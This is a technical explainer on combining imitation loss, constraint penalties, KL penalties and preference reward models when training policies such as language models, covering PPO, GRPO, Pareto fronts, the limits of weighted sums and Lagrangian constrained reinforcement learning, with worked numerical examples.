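# Training a policy on several objectives at once: imitation, constraint penalties and learned preferences

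## The three terms and how one objective joins them

Engineers who train a machine-learning system usually have several aims for it, but the training method needs a single number to optimise. They commonly combine the aims in a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation. They score each aim, multiply each score by a weight, add the results and adjust the system to raise the total. Developers of language models, driving systems and robot controllers all work this way, often with the same three aims: the system should copy good examples, avoid certain outcomes and behave in ways people like.

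The developers of an assistant that answers questions may have three sources of guidance: answers that people wrote as models of good behaviour, a list of content the assistant should not produce, and a team of judges who compare its answers. These can disagree. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A judge of helpfulness should prefer a complete, well-organised response, while a judge of harm should prefer one that refuses and mentions the legal risks.

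None of these signals is enough on its own. Written examples require a writer who knows how to do the task, and a system that only imitates cannot go much beyond the person it imitates. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) made both points in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* when they argued for adding comparisons, which only require someone to judge an outcome. But comparisons carry little information (a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, by their estimate), and people can only compare what the system already produces. A measure of harm is not enough either, because an assistant can get a perfect score by refusing every question.

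### The policy and the imitation term

A policy is the trained system viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or response. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the situation, $y$ is the action and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable parameters. For a car, $x$ might be the sensor readings and $y$ a steering angle. For a language model, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the language model's policy at the token level, where the model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the score typically arrives only when the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens.

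Behavioural cloning is supervised training that raises the probability of the actions recorded in demonstrations. Its loss, the number that training lowers, is the average negative log-probability of those actions over a dataset $D$:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the policy gives the recorded token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded token, so it is the same whether the rest of the probability went to a harmless synonym or to an insult. This loss is the imitation term when it is part of a larger objective.

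### The constraint cost

A constraint cost $C(x,y)$ is a number that measures how badly an output breaks a rule. In the simplest case it is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the violation is a collision, the expected cost

$$J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P},\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[C(x,y)\big]$$

is the probability of a collision, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of situations or prompts used in training. Designers can then set a limit $d$ and look for the policy with the highest reward among those with $J_C \le d$. The literature calls this setting a constrained Markov decision process.

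A limit on the expected cost is weaker than a ban on any cost above zero. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a ban covering every response to every prompt, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response complies. Their cost comes from a network trained on human judgments of harm. It is negative for harmless responses, so these can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

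### The preference reward model

People find it hard to give a response a consistent mark out of ten and easier to say which of two responses is better. A preference reward model is a network trained on such comparisons to predict which output people prefer. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns two scores into a probability:

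$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses score 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded comparisons. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the first response and 1.31 if the judge chose the second.

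Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted the scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero. Ibarz and colleagues treated the scale as arbitrary too, and rescaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05. They found that figure by trial because training was very sensitive to it. Readers therefore need to know the scale of the rewards to interpret published weights. If a team multiplies its rewards by ten and leaves the penalty weight unchanged, it cuts the penalty's relative influence to a tenth.

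The reward $r$ in what follows can come from a preference model or from other sources. Yang and colleagues also list fixed rules, such as checking a mathematical answer or running a program's tests, and language models that act as judges.

### The combined objective

Two more ingredients complete the sum. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of an earlier policy, and the KL penalty is a charge for the statistical distance between the trained policy and that copy. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the trained policy's own outputs of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The general objective, which training maximises, is then

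$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P},\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ weights the constraint penalty, $\beta$ the KL penalty and $\gamma$ the imitation term. Setting a weight to zero removes its part. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives the training objective of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, whose imitation term used ordinary pretraining text instead of demonstrations. Safe RLHF keeps every part and adjusts $\lambda$ during training until the policy meets the cost limit, which makes $\lambda$ a Lagrange multiplier.

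Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compliant answer to the serial-killer question has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1, and the refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0. The compliant answer scores higher with $\lambda = 1$ (1.0 to 0.5), but the refusal scores higher with $\lambda = 2$ (0.5 to 0). The order flips at $\lambda = 1.5$. The formula doesn't identify this threshold, so someone has to choose a $\lambda$ on the right side of it, and the same $\lambda$ has to work for every prompt.

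The KL weight decides how strongly the policy acts on such a difference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the best possible policy for a reward with a KL penalty and no imitation term. With the cost included in the reward, it is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

So the optimal policy reweights the reference policy's probabilities. In the example with $\lambda = 2$, the refusal scores 0.5 higher than the compliant answer. At $\beta = 0.5$, this multiplies the reference policy's odds of the refusal relative to the compliant answer by $e \approx 2.7$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ by $e^5 \approx 148$. If the compliant answer is a thousand times more likely than the refusal under the reference policy, it remains more likely even at $\beta = 0.1$.

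### Where each gradient comes from

Training changes $\theta$ in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The gradient of the imitation term is easy to compute because the data are fixed and the formula contains $\log \pi_\theta$ directly, so software can differentiate it.

Reward and cost are harder, because they depend on outputs that the policy itself samples, and the sampling step has no derivative. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$,

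$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side uses only the value of the reward. The procedure samples outputs, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Implementations first subtract a baseline from the score, which reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better the output did than expected. Outputs with a negative advantage become less likely.

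*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, puts imitation and reinforcement learning into one formula, a sum of log-probability gradients that are each multiplied by a coefficient. In imitation, the outputs come from a dataset and every coefficient is 1. In reinforcement learning, the outputs come from the current policy and the coefficient depends on the reward. A reward can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally, whereas a demonstration can introduce behaviour it has never produced.

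Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the older of the two common algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples without ruining the policy. A second network, the value function, supplies the baseline by predicting future reward. PPO calculates the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and clips it, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, the algorithm scored 0.82 with this clipping range and −0.39 with no limit.

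*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original work) and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. GRPO clips in the same way as PPO.

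When every sample for a problem succeeds or every sample fails, subtracting the group average makes all the advantages zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that only the KL penalty then supplies a gradient. A constraint cost can cancel in the same way. If all 64 sampled answers to a prompt are equally harmful, subtracting $\lambda C$ lowers every reward and the group average by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. However large the penalty weight, the policy learns nothing about harm from that prompt until some sample is less harmful than the others.

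### How the imitation term differs from the KL penalty

The imitation loss keeps the policy near the recorded data and the KL penalty keeps it near the reference policy, but they measure divergence in opposite directions. Lambert shows that minimising the behavioural-cloning loss is the same as minimising the divergence from the data to the policy, averaged over recorded examples, so the loss is large when the data contain something that the policy has stopped producing. The KL penalty measures the divergence from the policy to the reference, averaged over the policy's own outputs, so it is large when the policy produces something to which the reference policy assigns low probability.

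Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, which make up 50%, 49% and 1% of both the demonstrations and the reference policy's outputs. One trained policy almost never produces B, and another produces C more often than the reference policy does.

| Trained policy (A, B, C) | Imitation loss above its minimum | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% (drops B) | 1.57 | 0.62 |
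| 30%, 30%, 40% (takes up C) | 0.46 | 1.18 |

The imitation term penalizes the first policy more than three times as much as the second, while the KL penalty is nearly twice as large for the second as for the first. A team has reason to prefer the imitation term if it worries that its assistant will lose a skill, provided the data exercise that skill, and the KL penalty if it worries about strange outputs that happen to score well.

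The KL penalty and the imitation term can also tie the policy to different things. The KL penalty uses a reference policy, a network that assigns a probability to any output, while the imitation term uses a dataset, which covers only the examples in it. InstructGPT's training used a different target for each. The KL penalty tied the policy to the version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and the imitation term tied it to the much broader text of pretraining.

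PPO's clipping is a third kind of restraint, but it limits only how far the policy moves on one batch. The policy can still move a long way over thousands of batches, and only the KL penalty and the imitation term compare it with a fixed reference.

### In the loss, in the reward, or in stages

The objective above does not settle how an engineer should implement it, and the choice affects what the weights mean.

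A term added to the loss has its own gradient. The imitation term is always added to the loss because it uses recorded data, so there is no sampled output to reward. GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss, and *DeepSeekMath* explains that this keeps the advantage simpler to compute.

When a term is added to the reward, every later step that processes the reward also processes that term. The usual PPO recipe for language models subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token before it computes advantages, so the value function has to predict the penalty along with the preference score, and clipping can remove the gradient from both at once. Costs are often subtracted from the reward too. Dai and colleagues instead compute separate advantages for the reward and the cost, then combine them.

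The difference is easiest to see in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This stretches small differences, so a pair of responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 yields the same advantages as a pair with rewards of 0 and 1. The division would also stretch a KL penalty inside the reward, but it leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged, so the strength of that penalty relative to the reward varies from prompt to prompt even though $\beta$ is fixed. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards rewards that a program can check, and that many codebases for training reasoning models turn them off entirely.

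Developers can also train in successive stages instead of summing the terms. They first complete behavioural cloning, then fit a reward model, then train the policy on the reward. InstructGPT followed this order, with about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts for the three stages. An earlier objective affects a later stage only through the parameters it produced and, if the later stage has a KL penalty, through the reference policy. The balance between the objectives depends on the order of the stages and on when each one stops, not on a weight.

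Current practice mixes the methods. According to Lambert, the 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through four training stages that alternated imitation with reinforcement learning, and the last stage combined checkable rewards with preference reward models. Several newer recipes train separate specialists for different domains and then merge them into one model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. This approach moves part of the trade-off between objectives from the reward formula to the merging step but doesn't remove it.

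### What designers want and what they measure

The intended objective is what the designers want the policy to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy objective is the measurable score that training optimises instead. Every part of the formula for $J$, including the weights, belongs to the proxy, and each part captures the intended objective imperfectly, for different reasons.

Demonstrations come from a limited number of people and situations. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for InstructGPT. A policy may also learn something narrower than the examples were meant to teach. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues that trained a model to follow street directions such as "north" and "east", then tested it on "left" and "right". After imitation training, the share of correct steps on the new version fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. After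 reinforcement learning on the same task, it rose to 91.8%. The imitation loss did not reveal the drop because it measured performance only on the original directions.

Rules are incomplete; for example, a cost that counts collisions is zero for a near miss. Dai and colleagues had their annotators check responses against 14 categories of harm, so a response whose harm falls outside those categories counts as safe. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content, which they called "proxy criteria".

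Judges make mistakes and disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and that reward models fitted to some of those labellers predicted the choices of the others with about 70% accuracy. The labellers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. The KL penalty is also an imperfect measure, because it uses closeness to the reference policy as a proxy for fluency and general competence, and staying close preserves that policy's faults as well as its strengths.

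Sometimes the designers know about the gap and accept it. When a user asked for something harmful, InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first while producing the training data. For the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, the developers wrote, "this is what we really care about".

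## What a fixed weighted sum can and cannot reach

A weight in the combined objective sets an exchange rate between its terms. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1.5$, a change that adds one unit of constraint cost raises the objective only if it also adds more than 1.5 units of reward. The rate is the same for the first unit of cost as for the hundredth, but a team might accept a few rude answers in return for a more helpful assistant and then refuse any more, however much more helpful the assistant became. A constant rate restricts which policies training can produce, and it makes the result depend on the units of each term.

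### The Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always on the front, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. However, the front may also contain policies that do not have the highest sum under any weights.

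Suppose a team can choose among three assistants, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness. One answers every request in full and scores (10, 0), one gives partial answers and scores (4, 4), and one always refuses and scores (0, 10). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, their totals are $10w$, $4$ and $10(1-w)$. The larger of the first and last totals is always at least 5, so no choice of $w$ selects the assistant that gives partial answers. If that assistant scored (6, 6) instead, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

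Plotting each policy as a point, with one aim on each axis, shows why. Policies with equal totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights, and maximising the sum means moving that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching a point. The line can stop where the front bulges outwards but not in a dent, and (4, 4) lies in a dent between the outer two points. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the same argument for any number of aims, with a hyperplane in place of the line, and proposes changing the weights during training to explore more of the front.

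Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, examined this problem in engineering design, where weighted sums were already a standard way to generate the Pareto front. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, built three reinforcement learning test problems with known fronts and argued that a system should produce a set of policies that approximates the front. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, again report that methods which combine the objectives into one score often approximate the front poorly.

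### Mixing policies at random

The three-assistant example changes if the policy can act at random. The team could toss a coin for each request to decide whether to answer in full or refuse. The average score is then (5, 5), which beats the partial answers' (4, 4) on both aims. If the team allows random mixtures and judges them by their averages, the partial answers are no longer on the front, so it no longer matters that the weighted sum can't select them.

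This holds more generally. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, and gives an example in which this fails for deterministic policies. But a policy counts as reached even if it only ties for the highest total. At $w = 0.5$ the coin toss has a total of 5, and so do the assistant that always answers, the assistant that always refuses and every other mixture of the two. At $w = 0.51$ the assistant that always answers alone has the highest total. The weights therefore never single out the even mixture, and Qiu and colleagues note that weights can be a poor way to steer between policies even when they can reach every one.

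The reply is also limited because each single output of the mixture is still extreme. Half the users get a full answer that scores 0 for harmlessness, the other half get a refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness, and nobody gets a response that scores 4 on both. The averages may be all that matters when the aims are fuel use and journey time over a year, but when one aim is to avoid giving instructions for making a weapon, refusing one person does not make up for helping another.

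A team that cares about single outputs can build this into the score by using a formula other than a sum. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues favour, measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable score on each aim, weights the shortfalls and minimises the largest. With weights of 0.5 and a best score of 10 on each aim, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for either outer assistant and 3 for the partial answers, so the partial answers win. They also beat the coin toss if the team calculates the shortfall for each response and then averages, because the coin toss then gets 5. But if the team averages the scores first, the coin toss at (5, 5) has a weighted shortfall of 2.5 and wins again.

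Such formulas are harder to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attempts to use several of them in PPO. The formulas could in principle reach the dents, but the attempts failed. One variant replaced the value function's estimates with observed returns, which were too noisy for PPO's clipping to control.

How much a team loses by using a weighted sum depends on whether its aims conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Tchebycheff scalarisation to improve agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it carry out tasks. On one of its benchmarks, the front contained only two harnesses in the early rounds of the search, and by the last round a single harness was best on both aims. A front that small has no dent, so a weighted sum could have reached every harness on it.

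### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes this picture because it rewards a policy for spreading its probability as the reference policy does. Lambert's formula for the best policy has a short proof. Fix a prompt $x$ and write $s(y) = r(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)$ for the reward less the weighted cost. Define

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

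where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective, for any policy $\pi$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^{*}$ is the unique best policy.

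Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives a cautious response with probability 0.70, a helpful and safe one with 0.25 and a harmful one with 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, their costs are 0, 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. With no penalty, the three terms in $Z$ are $0.70$, $0.25\,e^{2} \approx 1.85$ and $0.05\,e^{4} \approx 2.73$. They add up to 5.28, so the harmful response gets $2.73/5.28 \approx 52\%$ of the probability, about ten times its share under the reference policy. A penalty shrinks only the third term, because the other two responses have zero cost.

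| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Cautious | Helpful and safe | Harmful | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 24% | 63% | 13% | 0.89 |
| 1.51 | 26% | 69% | 5% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 27% | 71% | 2% | 0.75 |

If the team wants at most 5% harmful responses, the third term must be at most $\tfrac{0.05}{0.95}(0.70 + 1.85) \approx 0.134$. Solving $0.05\,e^{(2-\lambda)/0.5} = 0.134$ gives $\lambda \approx 1.51$. No finite weight brings the share of harmful responses to zero, because the exponential is always positive.

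Raising the weight from 0 to 1 lowers the harmful share by 39 percentage points, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by another 11. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the general rule that, as the weight rises, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under the best policy at that weight, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. For a cost of 0 or 1 with harmful share $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. Adding 0.1 to the weight therefore lowers the share by about 5 points near $\lambda = 0$ but by about 1 point near $\lambda = 1.51$. Because the expected cost never rises with the weight, a team that can find the best policy for each weight can find the right weight by repeatedly halving an interval.

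A weight found this way works only for the reward scale on which the team found it. Suppose a new reward model ranks the responses in the same order but scores them 0, 2 and 4. At $\lambda = 1.51$, the harmful share rises from 5% to about 34%, although the rule and the judges' order of preference have not changed. Doubling $\lambda$ as well lowers the share to about 2%, below the original 5%. To recover the old policy, the team must double both $\lambda$ and $\beta$, because only the ratios $r/\beta$ and $\lambda/\beta$ enter the formula.

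The same weight also has different effects on different prompts. If a prompt has the original rewards but the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, a weight of 1.51 leaves about 20% of responses harmful.

### Even steps in the weight, uneven steps along the front

The KL penalty leaves a single best policy for every set of weights, so it removes the ties that made the coin toss impossible to select. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that this kind of penalty makes the problem strongly convex when we describe a policy by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Sweeping the weight from 0 to 1 then traces the whole front, provided that each aim's score includes the KL penalty and every policy visits every situation with some minimum frequency.

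But equal steps in the weight don't change the scores by equal amounts. In the example of the three assistants, suppose the reference policy uses each type of response a third of the time and $\beta = 1$. At $w = 0.5$, the best policy answers in full 42% of the time, refuses 42% of the time and gives partial answers otherwise, for average scores of (4.8, 4.8). At $w = 0.6$, the scores are (8.3, 1.5). Moving from 0.9 to 1.0 changes each score by less than 0.05. A team that tries evenly spaced weights would therefore get most of its policies near the two ends of the front and few near the middle. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by measuring distance along the front and choosing weights that space the points evenly.

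Another way around the problem is to choose the weights after training. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the best policy for several weighted rewards is proportional to a product of policies, each the best for one reward and raised to a power that depends on that reward's weight. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) build on this fact in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. They argue that reward weights are an unreliable control because rewards differ in scale, distribution and calibration. Their method trains one policy for each reward, plus one that captures the failures on any of them, and combines the policies' scores for each next token during generation. A user can then change the balance without retraining. The product formula is exact for whole responses, but combining scores one token at a time only approximates it.

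### Setting a limit instead of a weight

In the harmful-response example, the team wanted a rate of at most 5% and had to work backwards to a weight. A constrained formulation starts from the limit. Its standard setting is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In a Markov decision process, the next situation depends only on the current situation and the action taken. The problem is to maximise $J_R(\pi)$, the expected reward less the KL penalty, while keeping the expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ at or below the limit $d$.

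The Lagrangian turns the limit into a price:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$ (or any $\lambda$, if the cost is exactly at the limit), which leaves $J_R(\pi)$. The best policy against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem, whose optimal value is $P^{*}$.

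Training algorithms reverse the order by fixing $\lambda$ first and then finding the best policy for it. This is an ordinary weighted-sum problem because $\lambda d$ is a constant. The maximum is the dual function $g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda)$. It is never below $P^{*}$, because any policy that satisfies the limit has $\mathcal{L} \ge J_R$. The lowest value of $g$ is the tightest of these upper bounds, and its distance from $P^{*}$ is the duality gap.

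With a KL penalty and a single prompt, $g(\lambda) = \beta \log Z + \lambda d$. In the example, with $d = 0.05$, $g$ equals 0.832 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.585 at 1 and 0.577 at 2, with a minimum of 0.569 at 1.51. The policy at that minimum meets the limit and has an average reward of 0.789 and a KL penalty of 0.220. The difference is also 0.569, so the gap is zero.

The slope of $g$ is $d - J_C(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at weight $\lambda$. Moving downhill on $g$ therefore gives a simple rule for adjusting the multiplier:

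$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,[\,J_C(\pi_k) - d\,]\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it, but it never drops below zero. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast it moves. In the example, with $\eta = 2$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, the first update raises it to $2 \times (0.517 - 0.05) \approx 0.93$. The next two values are 1.12 and 1.22, and the multiplier slowly approaches 1.51. If the rewards double, the same rule raises the multiplier to about 2.64, and the harmful share returns to 5% without anyone retuning a weight.

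This calculation assumes the team finds the best policy before every update, which would be far too slow for a large network. Practical algorithms alternate between small steps on the policy and small steps on the multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues sample responses from a frozen model instead of training the policy. They use the closed formula to estimate the expected cost at each candidate $\lambda$, find the right value by binary search, and then rank new responses by $r - \lambda C$.

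### When a weight and a limit give the same policy

The zero gap in the example follows from a general result. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. The proof assumes that all rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The second assumption is known as Slater's condition.

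Their proof makes the coin-toss argument precise. Each policy has an occupation measure, which is how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Expected rewards and costs are linear in this measure. Take two policies, one best under a strict limit and one best under a loose limit. Some policy has an occupation measure halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost are also halfway between. The best reward at the limit halfway between the two is therefore at least the average of their best rewards. This makes the curve of best reward against limit concave, so a weighted sum can reach every point on it.

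A policy network has a finite number of parameters, so it cannot represent every possible rule. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the error by 100. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The loss grew as they made the policy's description of the map coarser, and with the coarsest description the agent could not learn the task. Their convergence result also assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for each multiplier.

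This helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* argues that the randomness of a language model's outputs makes its scores a non-convex function of its parameters, and so expects a fixed weighted sum to miss good policies. Paternain and colleagues consider the set of averages achievable across all random policies, which is convex. They can both be right, because a rich enough network has few places where its Pareto front curves inward, but gradient steps on its parameters may still fail to find the best policy for a given weight.

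Even when the constrained problem and its weighted version have the same optimal value (a zero duality gap), there may be no weights that single out the constrained problem's solution. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of locations 1 and 2, and otherwise as much time as possible at location 0, which it has to leave after every visit. The solution is to toss a coin at each step to choose between the two available moves. A weighted sum replaces the limits with weights on time spent at locations 1 and 2, relative to a weight of 1 for location 0. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to location 0 at every opportunity, but the weights do not make it divide the rest of its time evenly between locations 1 and 2.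 If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays forever at the location with that weight. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same total reward.

In this example, an adjustable multiplier oscillates. When it rises past 1, the agent switches to staying at a neglected location. The multiplier then falls, and the agent switches back. The agent meets its limits on average over time, but if a team stopped training and kept the latest policy, that policy would break them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes the multipliers as inputs, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. Averaging all the policies from training would also work in theory, but a team would have to store every version of the network.

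The difficulty arises when several policies tie for the highest weighted sum. A weighted-sum problem always has a deterministic solution, but a problem with limits often needs a random one, which can maximize the sum only if there is a tie. If a single policy maximizes the sum at the right multiplier, that policy is also the solution under the limit. A KL penalty with a positive $\beta$ guarantees that the ideal policy is unique. This is one reason to expect the equivalence to hold more closely in language-model training than in the location example, at least where developers keep the penalty on.

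### Constraints or penalties

Even if some fixed weight would give the right policy, a team still has to find it. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give three arguments that fixed weights are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements.

The first argument is that the right weight may not exist. Their example is to choose a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that makes $\cos x$ as small as possible while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, where the cosine is about 0.87. But minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ gives $x = \pi/2$ for every weight $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ for every weight above 1, which stays much further below the limit than necessary. The answer lies in the same kind of dent as before, and randomising again does better. Choosing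 0 or $\pi/2$ by coin toss gives an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, which is lower than 0.87. The argument is therefore strongest when a team must deliver one fixed thing, such as a network small enough to fit on a phone, and weaker for a random policy with a limit that applies only on average.

Their second reason applies even to convex problems. A weight sets a rate of exchange and not a level, so a team learns what level it has bought only after a full training run, and the weight rarely carries over to another model or task. A limit has the same units as the cost. An adjustable multiplier still needs a step size, but a poor step size slows training or makes it unstable without changing which problem the team is solving. (Measured comparisons of fixed and adjusted weights come later in this report.)

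The third reason is accountability. People can check and contest a claim like "at most 5% harmful responses", and relaxing it to 10% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight from 1.5 to 1.1 may have much the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues also set out the case for penalties. Many quantities, such as response length, have no natural threshold, so a hard limit would be arbitrary. A fixed weight needs no extra components, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, because it estimates the constrained quantity from small batches while both the policy and the multiplier keep changing. In the cosine example, the plain multiplier update does not converge, and they needed a damped version to find the solution. A policy that meets a limit on its training data may also break it on new data. They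 reply that a fixed penalty is no safer, which is true but does not solve the problem.

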